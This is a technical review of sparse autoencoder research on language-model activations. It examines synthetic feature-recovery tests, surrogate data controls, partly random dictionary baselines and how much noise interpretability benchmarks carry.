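A ReLU network without bias terms preserves some sparse structure. Multiplying its input by a positive number $a$ multiplies its output by $a$, so if only one feature is active and $x = a d$, the output is $a f(d)$ and the feature still has one direction, $f(d)$. When two features are active, the output generally isn't the sum of their separate outputs, so the sparse description becomes less accurate as more features are active together.

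Heap and colleagues illustrated this with three features in two dimensions. They drew the feature strengths from a heavy-tailed distribution, so one feature is often much stronger than the others and the points lie along "arms". The arms were still visible after the points passed through a random two-layer MLP, which favors the view that random networks preserve sparse structure. Fewer points lay between the arms, which suggests that the network also sharpened the structure. This is a single picture of a very small network, so it shows only that both effects are possible.

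Heap and colleagues' larger test used 512 features in 256 dimensions, with an average of five active at a time. As a control, they generated Gaussian inputs with the same mean and standard deviation. They passed both sets through a random two-layer MLP with 1,024 hidden units and trained autoencoders separately on the inputs and the outputs. Nobody knows the true features of the outputs, so they compared how much variance the autoencoders explained at each level of sparsity.

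On the inputs, autoencoders reached the same explained variance with a much sparser code for the data with features than for the Gaussian control. On the outputs, the code was only slightly sparser. Heap and colleagues conclude that the outputs of random MLPs look fairly sparse whatever the input, which favors the explanation that the MLP creates sparse structure over the explanation that it preserves it. If the MLP only preserved structure, the large gap between the two kinds of input should also appear in the outputs.

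However, a sparse code for the outputs needn't mean that the MLP created features. Even if its 1,024 hidden units were independent and equally variable, a random matrix that maps them to 256 outputs would spread the variance unevenly, giving the largest principal component about nine times the variance of the smallest. An autoencoder can reconstruct uneven data with fewer latents by concentrating on the directions with the most variance, which may explain some of the apparent sparsity.

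### Word vectors

Heap and colleagues repeated the test on GloVe vectors, which represent each of 400,000 words as a fixed list of numbers learned from the words it appears with. The gap between these vectors and their Gaussian control was smaller than for the synthetic data. This is modest evidence that word vectors already have sparse structure that a random network could preserve. Passing the GloVe vectors or the Gaussian control through a random MLP made them easier to reconstruct sparsely, which again favors the explanation that the random network creates sparse structure.

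The method section also lists Pythia embedding matrices as inputs, but the discussion of results covers only GloVe. Pythia's embeddings would be more informative about the random transformers, because one of the randomized versions received them. Heap and colleagues leave open which of the two effects matters more in a transformer.

Their transformer control gives some indirect evidence. It fed fresh random noise into a trained network, and the latents' descriptions performed at chance. Any sparse structure the network created from that noise therefore had no consistent relation to the text. The interpretable part of the random transformers' latents must then depend on consistent token vectors, which suggests that preservation explains the interpretability scores. Creation could still help explain why random networks reconstruct well.

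### Recovering known features

Researchers can also use synthetic data to check whether an autoencoder finds the right directions. In an early test, Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge generated activations from known features and trained a one-layer autoencoder on them with an L1 penalty, the sum-of-activations penalty that Bricken and colleagues later used. The autoencoder recovered the features.

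Their measure is mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). For $N$ true directions $f_i$ and latent directions $d_j$, it is

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(f_i, d_j) .$$

Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) equals 1 if every feature has a latent that points in exactly the same direction. Random dictionaries score above zero because, with many latents, some will be close to a given feature by chance. For 512 random latents in 256 dimensions, the expected score is about 0.2. MMCS can also count the same latent for two features. If two features have a cosine similarity of 0.6, a latent halfway between them has a similarity of 0.89 with each, so MMCS is high even though neither feature has its own latent.

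Heap and colleagues reproduced the result with the 512-feature data. They found that, with enough latents, autoencoders recovered the features almost perfectly, but only within a range of L1 penalties they call a "Goldilocks zone". On real activations, researchers can't tell where this range lies, because computing MMCS requires the true features.

Conjecture's first report showed substantial differences between synthetic data and language-model activations. *Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge on work from early 2023, describes a second attempt using a tiny language model with 64 neurons per MLP layer. This time the results looked much more like those for synthetic data. They estimated very tentatively that the layer had at least 512 features, eight times its number of dimensions. The estimate depends on the assumption that activations which behave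 like synthetic sparse data were generated in the same way.

### Many more features than dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that earlier synthetic tests were too easy because they typically used an expansion factor of about 2, while autoencoders for language models often use 32 or more. Their own test therefore used 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each feature was active independently of the others, with a strength close to 1.

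In the constant version, each feature is active with probability 0.00625, which gives $3{,}200 \times 0.00625 = 20$ active features on average. In the varied version, probabilities range from about one in 316,000 to one in 16, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and the average number of active features is again about 20. All the autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the number of features and the average number active.

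They tested TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders and a Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct activations from its first few latents alone as well as from the whole dictionary. The share of true features that each recovered was:

| Architecture | Constant frequency | Varied frequency |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
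| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The three autoencoders that failed in the constant version still explained about 67% of the variance there, and all four explained 71% in the varied version. A researcher could not have told from explained variance alone which autoencoders had found the features.

One reason is that a large dictionary can fit almost anything. By a rough calculation, an algorithm that picks 20 directions one at a time from 3,200 random ones could explain over 80% of the variance of pure 100-dimensional noise. The autoencoders' encoders are less flexible than this algorithm, but an explained variance of 67% is clearly possible without any true features.

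The task is also difficult because the features are crowded. Suppose an encoder measures each sample along the true feature directions. Active features would have readings of about 1, while the readings of inactive features would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.5, because they overlap with the active ones. Several dozen of the roughly 3,180 inactive features would then have readings above 1, compared with about ten of the active ones. An encoder with the correct directions would therefore still often choose the wrong latents.

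TopK's success in the constant version shows that the data contain enough information to learn the directions, so the other three failed at a solvable problem. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. That is plausible but somewhat surprising, because the number of active features varies between samples, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can adjust to this variation.

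The autoencoders recovered only 7–9% of the features, but these were almost exclusively the most frequent ones. In the varied version, the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, and the most frequent 43% for about 99%. A feature that fires once in 300,000 samples hardly affects the reconstruction error, so training creates little pressure to learn a latent for it. The dictionaries therefore describe common activity much better than one would expect from the recovery rate, but they are a poor basis for counting features.

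The experiment also treats features as independent, which real features are not. Korznikov and colleagues think this simplification makes the test easier. They add that TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, and they attribute that advantage to the synthetic setup.

### Correlated and hierarchical features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active at a time. About two thirds of the features belong to a hierarchy, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, as a feature for golden retrievers would require one for dogs. Features with the same parent are never active together, and features across the whole set are weakly correlated. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbor is about 0.15, which they estimate is about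 the overlap that a billion features would have in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

They trained dictionaries of only 4,096 latents because they assumed that dictionaries for language models are also smaller than the number of true features. They measured recovery with a stricter variant of MMCS that pairs latents and features one to one, so a latent halfway between two features counts only once. They also treated each latent as a detector for its nearest feature and computed its F1 score.

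No autoencoder detected the features reliably. The best, a Matryoshka autoencoder, reached an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for linear classifiers trained with the correct answers. Since the classifiers could detect the features in the activations, crowding alone doesn't explain the gap. Raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision.

Reconstruction quality again predicted feature recovery poorly. A Matching Pursuit autoencoder, which picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next, had the best reconstructions but recovered the features poorly. When the same features were packed into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its recovery fell. The other autoencoders' explained variance fell, as expected when features overlap more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matching Pursuit fits the accidental overlaps between features instead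 of the features themselves.

The two groups disagree about which architecture recovers features best. Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four architectures on the SynthSAEBench data, with these results:

| Architecture | Explained variance, L0 = 20 | MMCS, L0 = 20 | Explained variance, L0 = 100 | MMCS, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
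| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Matryoshka ranks last here but first in the benchmark's own results. The measures differ, and Korznikov and colleagues used L0 values on either side of the true 34, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied L0 from 15 to 45. Training settings could also matter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka did worse at low L0, apparently because of dead latents, a problem they partly fixed with an extra training term. They didn't test plain TopK, so their results can't confirm or refute its advantage. No published reply appears to settle which difference is responsible.

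Both studies show that architectures can fail to recover features even when every feature is a fixed direction, as the superposition hypothesis assumes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso infer that the problem lies in the autoencoders, not the hypothesis. This is true by construction for the synthetic data, but for language models the results show only that poor dictionaries are not evidence against the hypothesis.

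### Testing the scores on known features

Synthetic data can also show whether a measure of autoencoder quality works. For his audit of benchmarks, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on the SynthSAEBench data and added four comparison cases:

- an autoencoder with random weights
- a random-weight autoencoder with its threshold set so that about 25 latents are active per sample
- a trained autoencoder whose decoder directions he had shuffled among the latents
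- a perfect "oracle" whose latents have the true directions and activations of the 4,096 most frequent features

A good measure should rank the oracle first and the damaged autoencoders last. In the autoencoder with a shuffled decoder, latents still fire on the right inputs but write the wrong directions. Fuzzing and detection use only a latent's activations, so they would give this autoencoder the same scores as the undamaged one. High scores on those tests are therefore not evidence that the decoder directions are correct, which matters because the superposition argument treats those directions as the model's features.

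### Too few active latents

A dictionary can have wrong directions even without superposition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed this in *Sparse but Wrong* with five orthogonal features in a 20-dimensional space. On average two features were active, and the first tended to be active with each of the others. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. When they set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, the latents for the other four features each picked up a small part of the first feature. When the first feature tended to be absent while the others were active, the latents picked up a negative part of it instead.

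Latents mix features because this reduces the reconstruction error. Suppose two features at right angles, A and B, each have strength 1 when active, and B is active in half the cases where A is. The autoencoder can use only one latent. If that latent represents A alone, the squared error is 0 when B is absent and 1 when B is present, for an average of 0.5. If it represents A plus half of B, the squared error is always 0.25, but the latent no longer represents a single feature.

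In a larger test with 50 features in 100 dimensions, the true L0 was 11. At an L0 of 5, a trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one with the true features had 4.88. Comparing the two at equal sparsity, the usual method, would therefore lead a researcher to reject the correct dictionary. Every latent was affected when L0 was too low, but many were still correct when it was too high. Lowering L0 to the right value during training produced the correct features, while raising it from too low a value did not fully repair the dictionary.

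These toy models have fewer features than dimensions, and their features don't overlap, so the errors come only from correlation and too few active latents. Real features are correlated too. For instance, few texts mention both Harry Potter and French poetry, so a latent for one might contain a negative component of the other.

To look for the problem in language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the average overlap between decoder directions, which should rise when latents share pieces of the same features. In the toy models, this overlap was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and sparse probing worked best at roughly the same L0. The measure is less informative at higher L0, since the overlap stayed almost flat over a wide range for one Gemma layer. They found that many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

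If this is right, many latents that scored well in comparisons with neurons may be mixtures. The autoencoders that Paulo and colleagues scored in Gemma 2 9B had as few as 32 active latents per token. A latent for French poetry with a small negative Harry Potter component would still fire mostly on French poetry, so a judge could predict its activations well. The evidence for such mixing in language models is indirect, because low probing scores and overlapping decoder directions could have other causes.

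### Surrogate activations

Known features let researchers test whether an autoencoder works, but not whether a language model's activations have sparse structure. One way to test this is to make a surrogate, an artificial copy of the real activations that keeps some of their statistics and destroys the rest. Anything an autoencoder achieves equally well on the surrogate can't be due to what the copy lacks. Three designs differ in how much they keep:

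| Surrogate | How to make it | Keeps | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, matched mean and variance | Draw each coordinate independently from a normal distribution | Each coordinate's mean and variance | Relations between coordinates, heavy tails |
| Gaussian, matched covariance | Draw whole vectors from a normal distribution | Means, variances and correlations, and so the principal components | Heavy tails and all other non-Gaussian structure |
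| Shuffled coordinates | Shuffle each coordinate's values across tokens, separately for each coordinate | Each coordinate's exact distribution | All relations between coordinates |

Heap and colleagues used the first design for their synthetic data and word vectors. It is the weakest control, because correlations between coordinates can by themselves make real data easier to reconstruct than the copy. These correlations, rather than sparse features, may therefore explain part of the gap between the GloVe vectors and their control.

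Matching the covariance removes this explanation. For example, the fixed principal components in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* would explain the same share of variance in a Gaussian copy with the same covariance, even though the copy has no sparse features. So only the explained variance that an autoencoder can't achieve on such a copy matters for superposition. ICA also can't identify any particular directions in the copy, because once the variances are equalized, no direction has heavier tails than any other.

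Shuffling coordinates is harder to interpret. Suppose a feature with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ fires with strength 5 on one token in a hundred and nothing else is active, so those tokens have the activation $(3, 4)$. After shuffling, the 3 and the 4 fall on the same token only about once in 10,000 tokens, and nearly all active tokens are $(3, 0)$ or $(0, 4)$. The original feature is gone, but the data are still sparse, with one direction along each coordinate axis.

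In an MLP layer with mostly inactive neurons, an autoencoder could therefore reconstruct the shuffled copy very well by learning one latent per neuron. Good reconstruction of the copy wouldn't show that the original layer lacks features spread across several neurons. In the residual stream, each coordinate combines many features and is often close to normally distributed, so shuffling gives nearly the same result as the first Gaussian design, except for coordinates with occasional extreme values.

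These surrogates are not useful for interpretability scores. The artificial vectors don't come from text, so descriptions of their latents would score at chance, as they did for the transformer that received random noise. Transformers with random weights are a better control for interpretability because their activations still come from text.

A direct test would be to train the same autoencoder on a language model's activations and on a Gaussian copy with the same covariance, then compare the variance explained at each L0. If the autoencoder explained much more variance in the real activations, that would be evidence of structure beyond correlations. To find out whether training created that structure, one would need to repeat the comparison on a transformer with random weights, since random MLPs may also produce non-Gaussian activations.

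## Dictionaries with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomized part of the autoencoder itself, rather than the transformer or its activations, and tested it on real activations. They reasoned that if training finds meaningful directions, a trained dictionary should do much better than one with random parts. In their headline results, the partly random dictionaries score close to the trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines, and each baseline falls clearly short of the trained dictionary on at least one measure.

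### What each baseline still learns

Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B at layers 12 and 19 (of 26) and of Llama 3 8B at layer 16 (of 32). The expansion factor was 32, which gives 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. Each autoencoder saw 500 million tokens of web text, and L0 ranged from 80 to 320. They compared fully trained autoencoders with three baselines:

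| Baseline | What stays random | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | The direction each latent writes | The encoder and the thresholds |
| Frozen encoder | The direction each latent detects | The thresholds and the decoder |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The direction each latent writes, but only partly: it must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start | The encoder, the thresholds and, within that limit, the decoder |

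All of these dictionaries are partly trained. With a frozen or soft-frozen decoder, training can still adjust the whole encoder, which determines which texts activate each latent and has about 170 million weights in the Gemma autoencoders. With a frozen encoder, the pattern each latent responds to is fixed, but training still sets the threshold.

The way the random directions are drawn also matters. Korznikov and colleagues tried drawing them uniformly over all angles and from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the real activations. For each baseline, they reported whichever worked better in the main comparison, which was the covariance version for the frozen decoder and the uniform version for the other two. The frozen decoder therefore contains some information about the directions in which the activations vary most.

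### Reconstruction

These are the results for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160. Probing and editing scores are explained below.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
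| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

JumpReLU autoencoders gave similar results, with an explained variance of 0.85 for the trained version, 0.79 for the soft-frozen decoder, 0.58 for the frozen decoder and 0.60 for the frozen encoder. Only the soft-frozen decoder comes close to the trained version, though it leaves about 40% more variance unexplained. The gap is wider in Llama, where the soft-frozen BatchTopK autoencoder explained 0.70 of the variance and the trained one 0.81.

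Korznikov and colleagues regard the scores of the two strictly frozen versions as non-trivial. A rough calculation shows how much of the frozen decoder's score comes from the number of directions alone. Suppose that an activation is pure noise with no preferred direction, and that the autoencoder keeps the 160 random directions that match it best. Let $b_i$ be the cosine similarity between the activation and the $i$-th of these. If the reconstruction adds up the directions in proportion to $b_i$, with the best overall scale, it explains a share

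$$\frac{s}{1+s}, \qquad s = \sum_{i=1}^{160} b_i^2$$

of the variance. For 73,728 directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, $s$ is about 0.69 and the share is 0.41. For Llama, with 131,072 directions in 4,096 dimensions, it is 0.30. The frozen decoders with uniform directions actually explained 0.43 and 0.40 in the two Gemma layers and 0.27 in Llama. They reconstructed real activations about as well as they would have reconstructed noise.

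This supports Korznikov and colleagues' warning about reconstruction, because an explained variance of 0.4 is possible even when the data has no structure. It also means that the trained autoencoders' 0.81 to 0.89 far exceeds what random directions achieve with this simple kind of encoder. A slower search that picks directions one at a time would do better on noise, but these autoencoders compute all their latents in one pass.

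### Interpretability scores

To measure interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues randomly sampled 200 latents from each autoencoder with an L0 of 160, excluding those that fired on fewer than one token in a million. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, described each latent from up to 15 of its top activating texts. It then used the description to classify 50 activating and 50 random non-activating texts, and the score is its accuracy.

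The trained BatchTopK latents scored 0.90 on average and the soft-frozen ones 0.88. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

That difference makes sense because the test doesn't use the decoder directions. The soft-frozen decoder baseline has a fully trained encoder, so its high score shows that latents can be interpretable even when their decoder directions must stay near their random starting values. It doesn't show that randomly chosen activation patterns are interpretable. The frozen encoder baseline tests that, and most of its latents are not interpretable.

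Paulo and colleagues' autoencoder with random, untrained directions scored close to chance in Llama 3.1 8B, which supports the same conclusion. The two studies used different judges and texts, but those differences alone can't explain the gap between near-chance accuracy and 0.88. Most of the readability in the soft-frozen dictionary probably comes from the parts that training changed.

Korznikov and colleagues also inspected the best-scoring of the 200 latents. In the soft-frozen dictionary, they found latents for expressions about future events and for words describing kindness. In the frozen-encoder dictionary, they found one for names of sports teams. These examples show that a fixed random direction with a learned threshold can sometimes detect a recognizable topic. Because the examples were chosen from the highest scores, they are weak evidence about typical latents.

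Korznikov and colleagues ran a smaller check on CLIP, a model that relates images to text. They compared pretrained autoencoders from four layers with autoencoders of the same design whose weights were entirely random, looking only at latents that fire on fewer than 0.1% of inputs. The comparison consists of example images at four levels of activation, so readers have to judge how coherent each set looks.

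### Sparse probing

Korznikov and colleagues also ran the SAEBench probing test that Liu and Han used for independent components. They trained classifiers on one or five latents, using five datasets that cover professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics.

With a single latent, the frozen baselines scored close to the trained dictionaries. At an L0 of 225, the BatchTopK frozen decoder and the trained version both scored 0.70, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65. Across all sparsity levels and both architectures at layer 12, the gaps between frozen and trained versions ranged from 0.001 to 0.07.

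With five latents, the trained dictionary was clearly ahead at layer 12, at 0.85 against 0.80 for the frozen decoder. The soft-frozen decoder, which almost matched the trained version on reconstruction and interpretability, scored only 0.72, no better than the frozen encoder. The order of the baselines varied between sites:

| BatchTopK, 5 latents | Trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
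|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Gemma, layer 19 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Llama, layer 16 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The trained dictionary leads throughout, but in Llama it beats the soft-frozen decoder by only 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues summarize each comparison using the best baseline for that metric. This is a sensible way to set a high bar for new autoencoders, but it makes partly random dictionaries look better overall than any one of them is.

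Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the larger gaps with five latents arise because frozen dictionaries are worse at combining complementary information from several latents.

### Causal editing

The RAVEL editing benchmark is the same kind of test that Chaudhary and Geiger ran on cities, countries and continents. Its score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves the other facts unchanged.

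At layer 12 of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.72–0.74 at an L0 of 160 or more. The soft-frozen decoder matched it and reached 0.78 at an L0 of 320. The frozen decoder scored between 0.55 and 0.62, and the frozen encoder about 0.64.

The baseline for these scores is about 0.5, because an edit that changes nothing never changes the intended fact and always preserves the others. At an L0 of 160, the trained version scores 0.22 above this baseline, the soft-frozen decoder 0.23, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder only 0.05. The frozen decoder therefore keeps about a quarter of the trained version's advantage, even though its raw score is 0.55 and the trained version's is 0.72. This makes sense because an edit writes the decoder's directions into the residual stream, and a frozen decoder can only write random ones.

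At the other two sites, the baselines match the trained dictionaries mainly because no dictionary could edit the facts cleanly. Every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the trained ones, which reached 0.51 at layer 19 and 0.53 in Llama. The evidence that a partly random dictionary edits as well as a trained one therefore comes from one layer of one model, and applies only to the soft-frozen decoder.

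### How random a soft-frozen dictionary is

The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline on most measures, so the interpretation of the whole comparison depends on how much freedom it has. Each latent must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, which lets it move up to about 37 degrees in any direction.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that this leaves almost no room to learn features. For a feature direction chosen at random, they bound the probability that it lies inside any of the $m$ cones by

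$$m \, e^{-n \tau^2 / 2},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\tau = 0.8$. With $m = 73{,}728$ and $n = 2{,}304$, this is about $10^{-316}$. So a soft-frozen latent has essentially no chance of pointing exactly along a given feature.

But a latent doesn't need to match a feature exactly to be useful. Suppose a latent starts at a random direction $w$ that is orthogonal to a feature $f$. Training can move it to

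$$d = 0.8\,w + 0.6\,f .$$

This direction has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its start, so it meets the constraint, and its similarity with the feature is 0.6. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in size, so 0.6 is roughly 29 times that. More generally, a latent that starts with a similarity of $c$ to the feature can reach

$$0.8\,c + 0.6\sqrt{1 - c^2} .$$

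Among 73,728 random starting directions, the closest to any given feature has a similarity of about 0.09 with it, which allows that latent to reach a similarity of 0.67 with the feature. The constraint applies to each latent separately, so nearly every latent could reach about 0.6 at the same time, each with a different target.

A single latent of this kind reconstructs its feature poorly. If only the feature is active, the latent can explain at most $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of the activation's squared length, because the random part $0.8\,w$ adds error. Several latents can do better together. If $k$ latents all lean towards the same feature from unrelated starts, their random parts partly cancel and they explain

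$$\frac{0.36\,k}{0.36\,k + 0.64}$$

of it, which is 53% for two latents and 85% for ten. With 160 latents active on each token, a soft-frozen dictionary has plenty of room for such combinations. Whether it uses them is a separate question that this arithmetic can't answer.

Soft-frozen latents are therefore only partly random, since up to 36% of a latent's squared length can be learned and its encoder is unrestricted. The reconstruction results suggest that the learned part matters a great deal. At layer 12, starting from uniform random directions, the frozen decoder explained 0.43 of the variance, the soft-frozen one 0.79 and the fully trained one 0.85. Movement within the cone thus accounts for about 84% of the gain from training the decoder. A stricter limit would test the idea of a random dictionary better, because a latent that starts orthogonal to a target direction could then reach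 a similarity of only 0.31 at $\tau = 0.95$ and 0.14 at $\tau = 0.99$.

A soft-frozen dictionary can have interpretable latents with the wrong decoder directions, like the autoencoder whose decoder directions Chanin shuffled. A latent could fire on exactly the right texts, get a high score, and still have a decoder direction 53 degrees from the feature's.

### Lazy training

Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen decoder to test an explanation they call lazy training. In machine learning theory, this term describes networks so large that they can fit their data while their weights barely change from their starting values. In an autoencoder, it would mean that training reduces the reconstruction error by slightly adjusting a huge set of random directions, without finding new ones.

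The evidence comes from a JumpReLU autoencoder with an L0 of 160. After 5% of the training steps, it explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its decoder directions were still close to where they started. After 10%, it explained 0.82, and the similarities between the decoder directions and their starting values were concentrated near 0.8. Most of the improvement in reconstruction therefore came before the directions had moved very far.

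But this covers only the first tenth of training, and a similarity of 0.8 already allows the 0.6 alignment described above. The soft-frozen results also show that the directions matter later in training. Limiting the decoder to within 37 degrees of its start lowered explained variance by 0.07 at layer 12 and 0.11 in Llama. The limit should have had little or no effect if the trained decoder stayed within that range anyway, so fully trained dictionaries probably leave their cones in ways that help reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues describe the adjustments as "vanishingly small", which seems too strong for changes of up to 37 degrees.

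*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* gives the hypothesis some support. It compares the decoders of autoencoders trained from different random seeds, using random dictionaries as a baseline for similarity. In runs with little compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between decoders stayed within 1.5% of the random baseline. Lazy training predicts this, since each dictionary would stay near its own initialization.

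Longer training seems to move some latents further from their random starting points. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that about 30% of latents recur when researchers train the same autoencoder from different seeds. Unrelated random dictionaries would share almost none, so the recurring latents must have moved to directions that the data determine. The other 70% may depend on the starting point, which fits a weaker version of the hypothesis, that training is lazy for many latents but not all.

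### Random coverage

Korznikov and colleagues offer a second explanation for the probing and editing results. With tens of thousands of latents, some will align with any given concept by chance, and selection procedures will find them. A frozen encoder could therefore score well on probing without having learned the concept.

This is plausible for probing with one latent. The procedure chooses the best of 73,728 latents using labeled examples, and the best of many weak detectors can look fairly good. Real activations also vary mostly along relatively few directions, which makes a useful alignment by chance more likely than if they varied evenly across all 2,304 dimensions.

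Coverage doesn't explain the interpretability scores, although Korznikov and colleagues connect the two. They scored a random sample of latents, so a larger dictionary doesn't make the sample more likely to include good ones. If one latent in a thousand matched a concept by chance, a sample of 200 would usually contain none. The soft-frozen decoder's average score of 0.88 must therefore reflect typical latents, and a learned encoder is a simpler explanation.

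Coverage also doesn't fully explain the editing results. The frozen decoder is the weakest baseline on that test, even though it has as many directions to choose from as the others. The version that matches the trained dictionary is the one whose directions can change during training.

### A criticism of the metrics

Korznikov and colleagues changed their conclusion between versions of the paper. In the first abstract, from February 2026, they concluded that autoencoders in their current state "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the revised abstract, on the ICML 2026 website, they conclude that current metrics are not enough to certify that autoencoders have learned meaningful features. They also write that they don't intend the work as "a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm".

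If a dictionary with a partly random decoder can score 0.88 on interpretability, a score of 0.90 can't show that decoder directions are right. This doesn't mean the directions in the trained dictionary are wrong, because the trained dictionary might have found features that the test doesn't measure. Heap and colleagues narrowed their claim about random transformers in much the same way.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new autoencoder train all three baselines on the same data, evaluate them on every metric used to argue that the new design learns meaningful features, and repeat the runs with several seeds. They advise judging the gap on each metric separately instead of giving an overall pass or fail. They note that the baselines don't yet cover transcoders, which have a different training objective and would need their own random controls.

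### Noise in the comparison

The strongest follow-up is Chanin's audit of SAEBench, which cites the frozen baselines and measures how precise the same benchmarks are. He ran each test five times on one unchanged Gemma 2 2B autoencoder, varying only the random seed of the evaluation. From the spread he computed the smallest difference between two single runs that would be reliable at the 95% level:

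| Test | Smallest reliable difference | Trained minus best baseline, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, 1 latent | 0.035 | 0.03 |
| Probing, 5 latents | 0.012 | 0.05 |
| Interpretability score | 0.016 | 0.02 |
| Causal editing | 0.004 | −0.01 |

The right-hand column comes from Korznikov and colleagues' BatchTopK results. The single-latent probing gap, 0.72 against 0.69, is within the noise, so we can't tell from the headline result whether the trained dictionary is better. The gap with five latents is four times the threshold. The interpretability gap is just above Chanin's threshold, but Korznikov and colleagues used a different sample of latents and different texts, so the threshold applies only roughly.

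Chanin's thresholds do not account for variation between training runs, which is sometimes much larger. Across Korznikov and colleagues' repeated runs, the trained dictionary's editing score had a standard deviation of 0.05, far above the noise in the editing test. A difference of 0.01 between the trained and soft-frozen dictionaries is therefore not evidence that either is better.

Failing to find a difference with a noisy test is weak evidence that none exists, but the noise also weakens claims, based on the same tests, that one autoencoder is better than another by a similar margin. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder from three seeds each, and a different variant scored best on the single-latent probing test for each seed.

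He also used synthetic data with known features to check whether dictionaries with more accurate directions score higher on probing. The rank correlation between single-latent probing accuracy and similarity to the true directions was 0.70 across autoencoders of several architectures. But accuracy saturated when probes used more latents. With 16 latents, almost every trained autoencoder exceeded 0.99 on detecting single features, though their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A dictionary with mediocre directions can therefore do nearly as well at probing as a much better one, which may partly explain why frozen baselines look good.

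Chanin recommends a newer version of the test, sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes its classifiers by cross-validation. With one latent, the smallest reliable difference on sae-probes was 0.004, about a ninth of that on the older test. Running the frozen baselines on sae-probes would show whether the single-latent gap is real.

### Tests that separate learned from random dictionaries

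Some newer comparisons do find a clear advantage for trained dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses latents to match entries that mean the same thing, for example in biomedical vocabularies, and gives more weight to rarely active latents. As a control, it replaces the encoder with a random one that has the same width (131,072 latents) and nearly the same sparsity (123 active latents on average, against 128).

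Before running the control, the researchers decided that if the random dictionary came within noise of the trained one on at least eight of 16 comparisons, they would attribute their results to the weighting of rare latents and not to learned features. On the biomedical tasks, the trained dictionary beat the random one by 0.10 to 0.13 in mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the correct match's rank. The random dictionary also did worse on these tasks than the model's original activations. The researchers concluded that sparsity and rarity weighting are not enough without learned features.

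The random encoder was a weak baseline in that it used a single threshold for all latents. As a result, 11% of them never fired in the sample used to set the threshold, and the median number of active latents was only 50. Korznikov and colleagues freeze the encoder but train the thresholds and decoder, so their version might have done better.

*SAE-Audit* (2026) reports a similar result in predicting the outcomes of clinical trials. Classifiers built on trained latents generally did better than those built on a random dictionary, even when the random dictionary supplied the same number of units. But the random dictionary had no learned threshold, so about half of its directions were active on each token. Part of the trained latents' advantage may therefore come from their sparsity, which also complicates comparisons with neurons.

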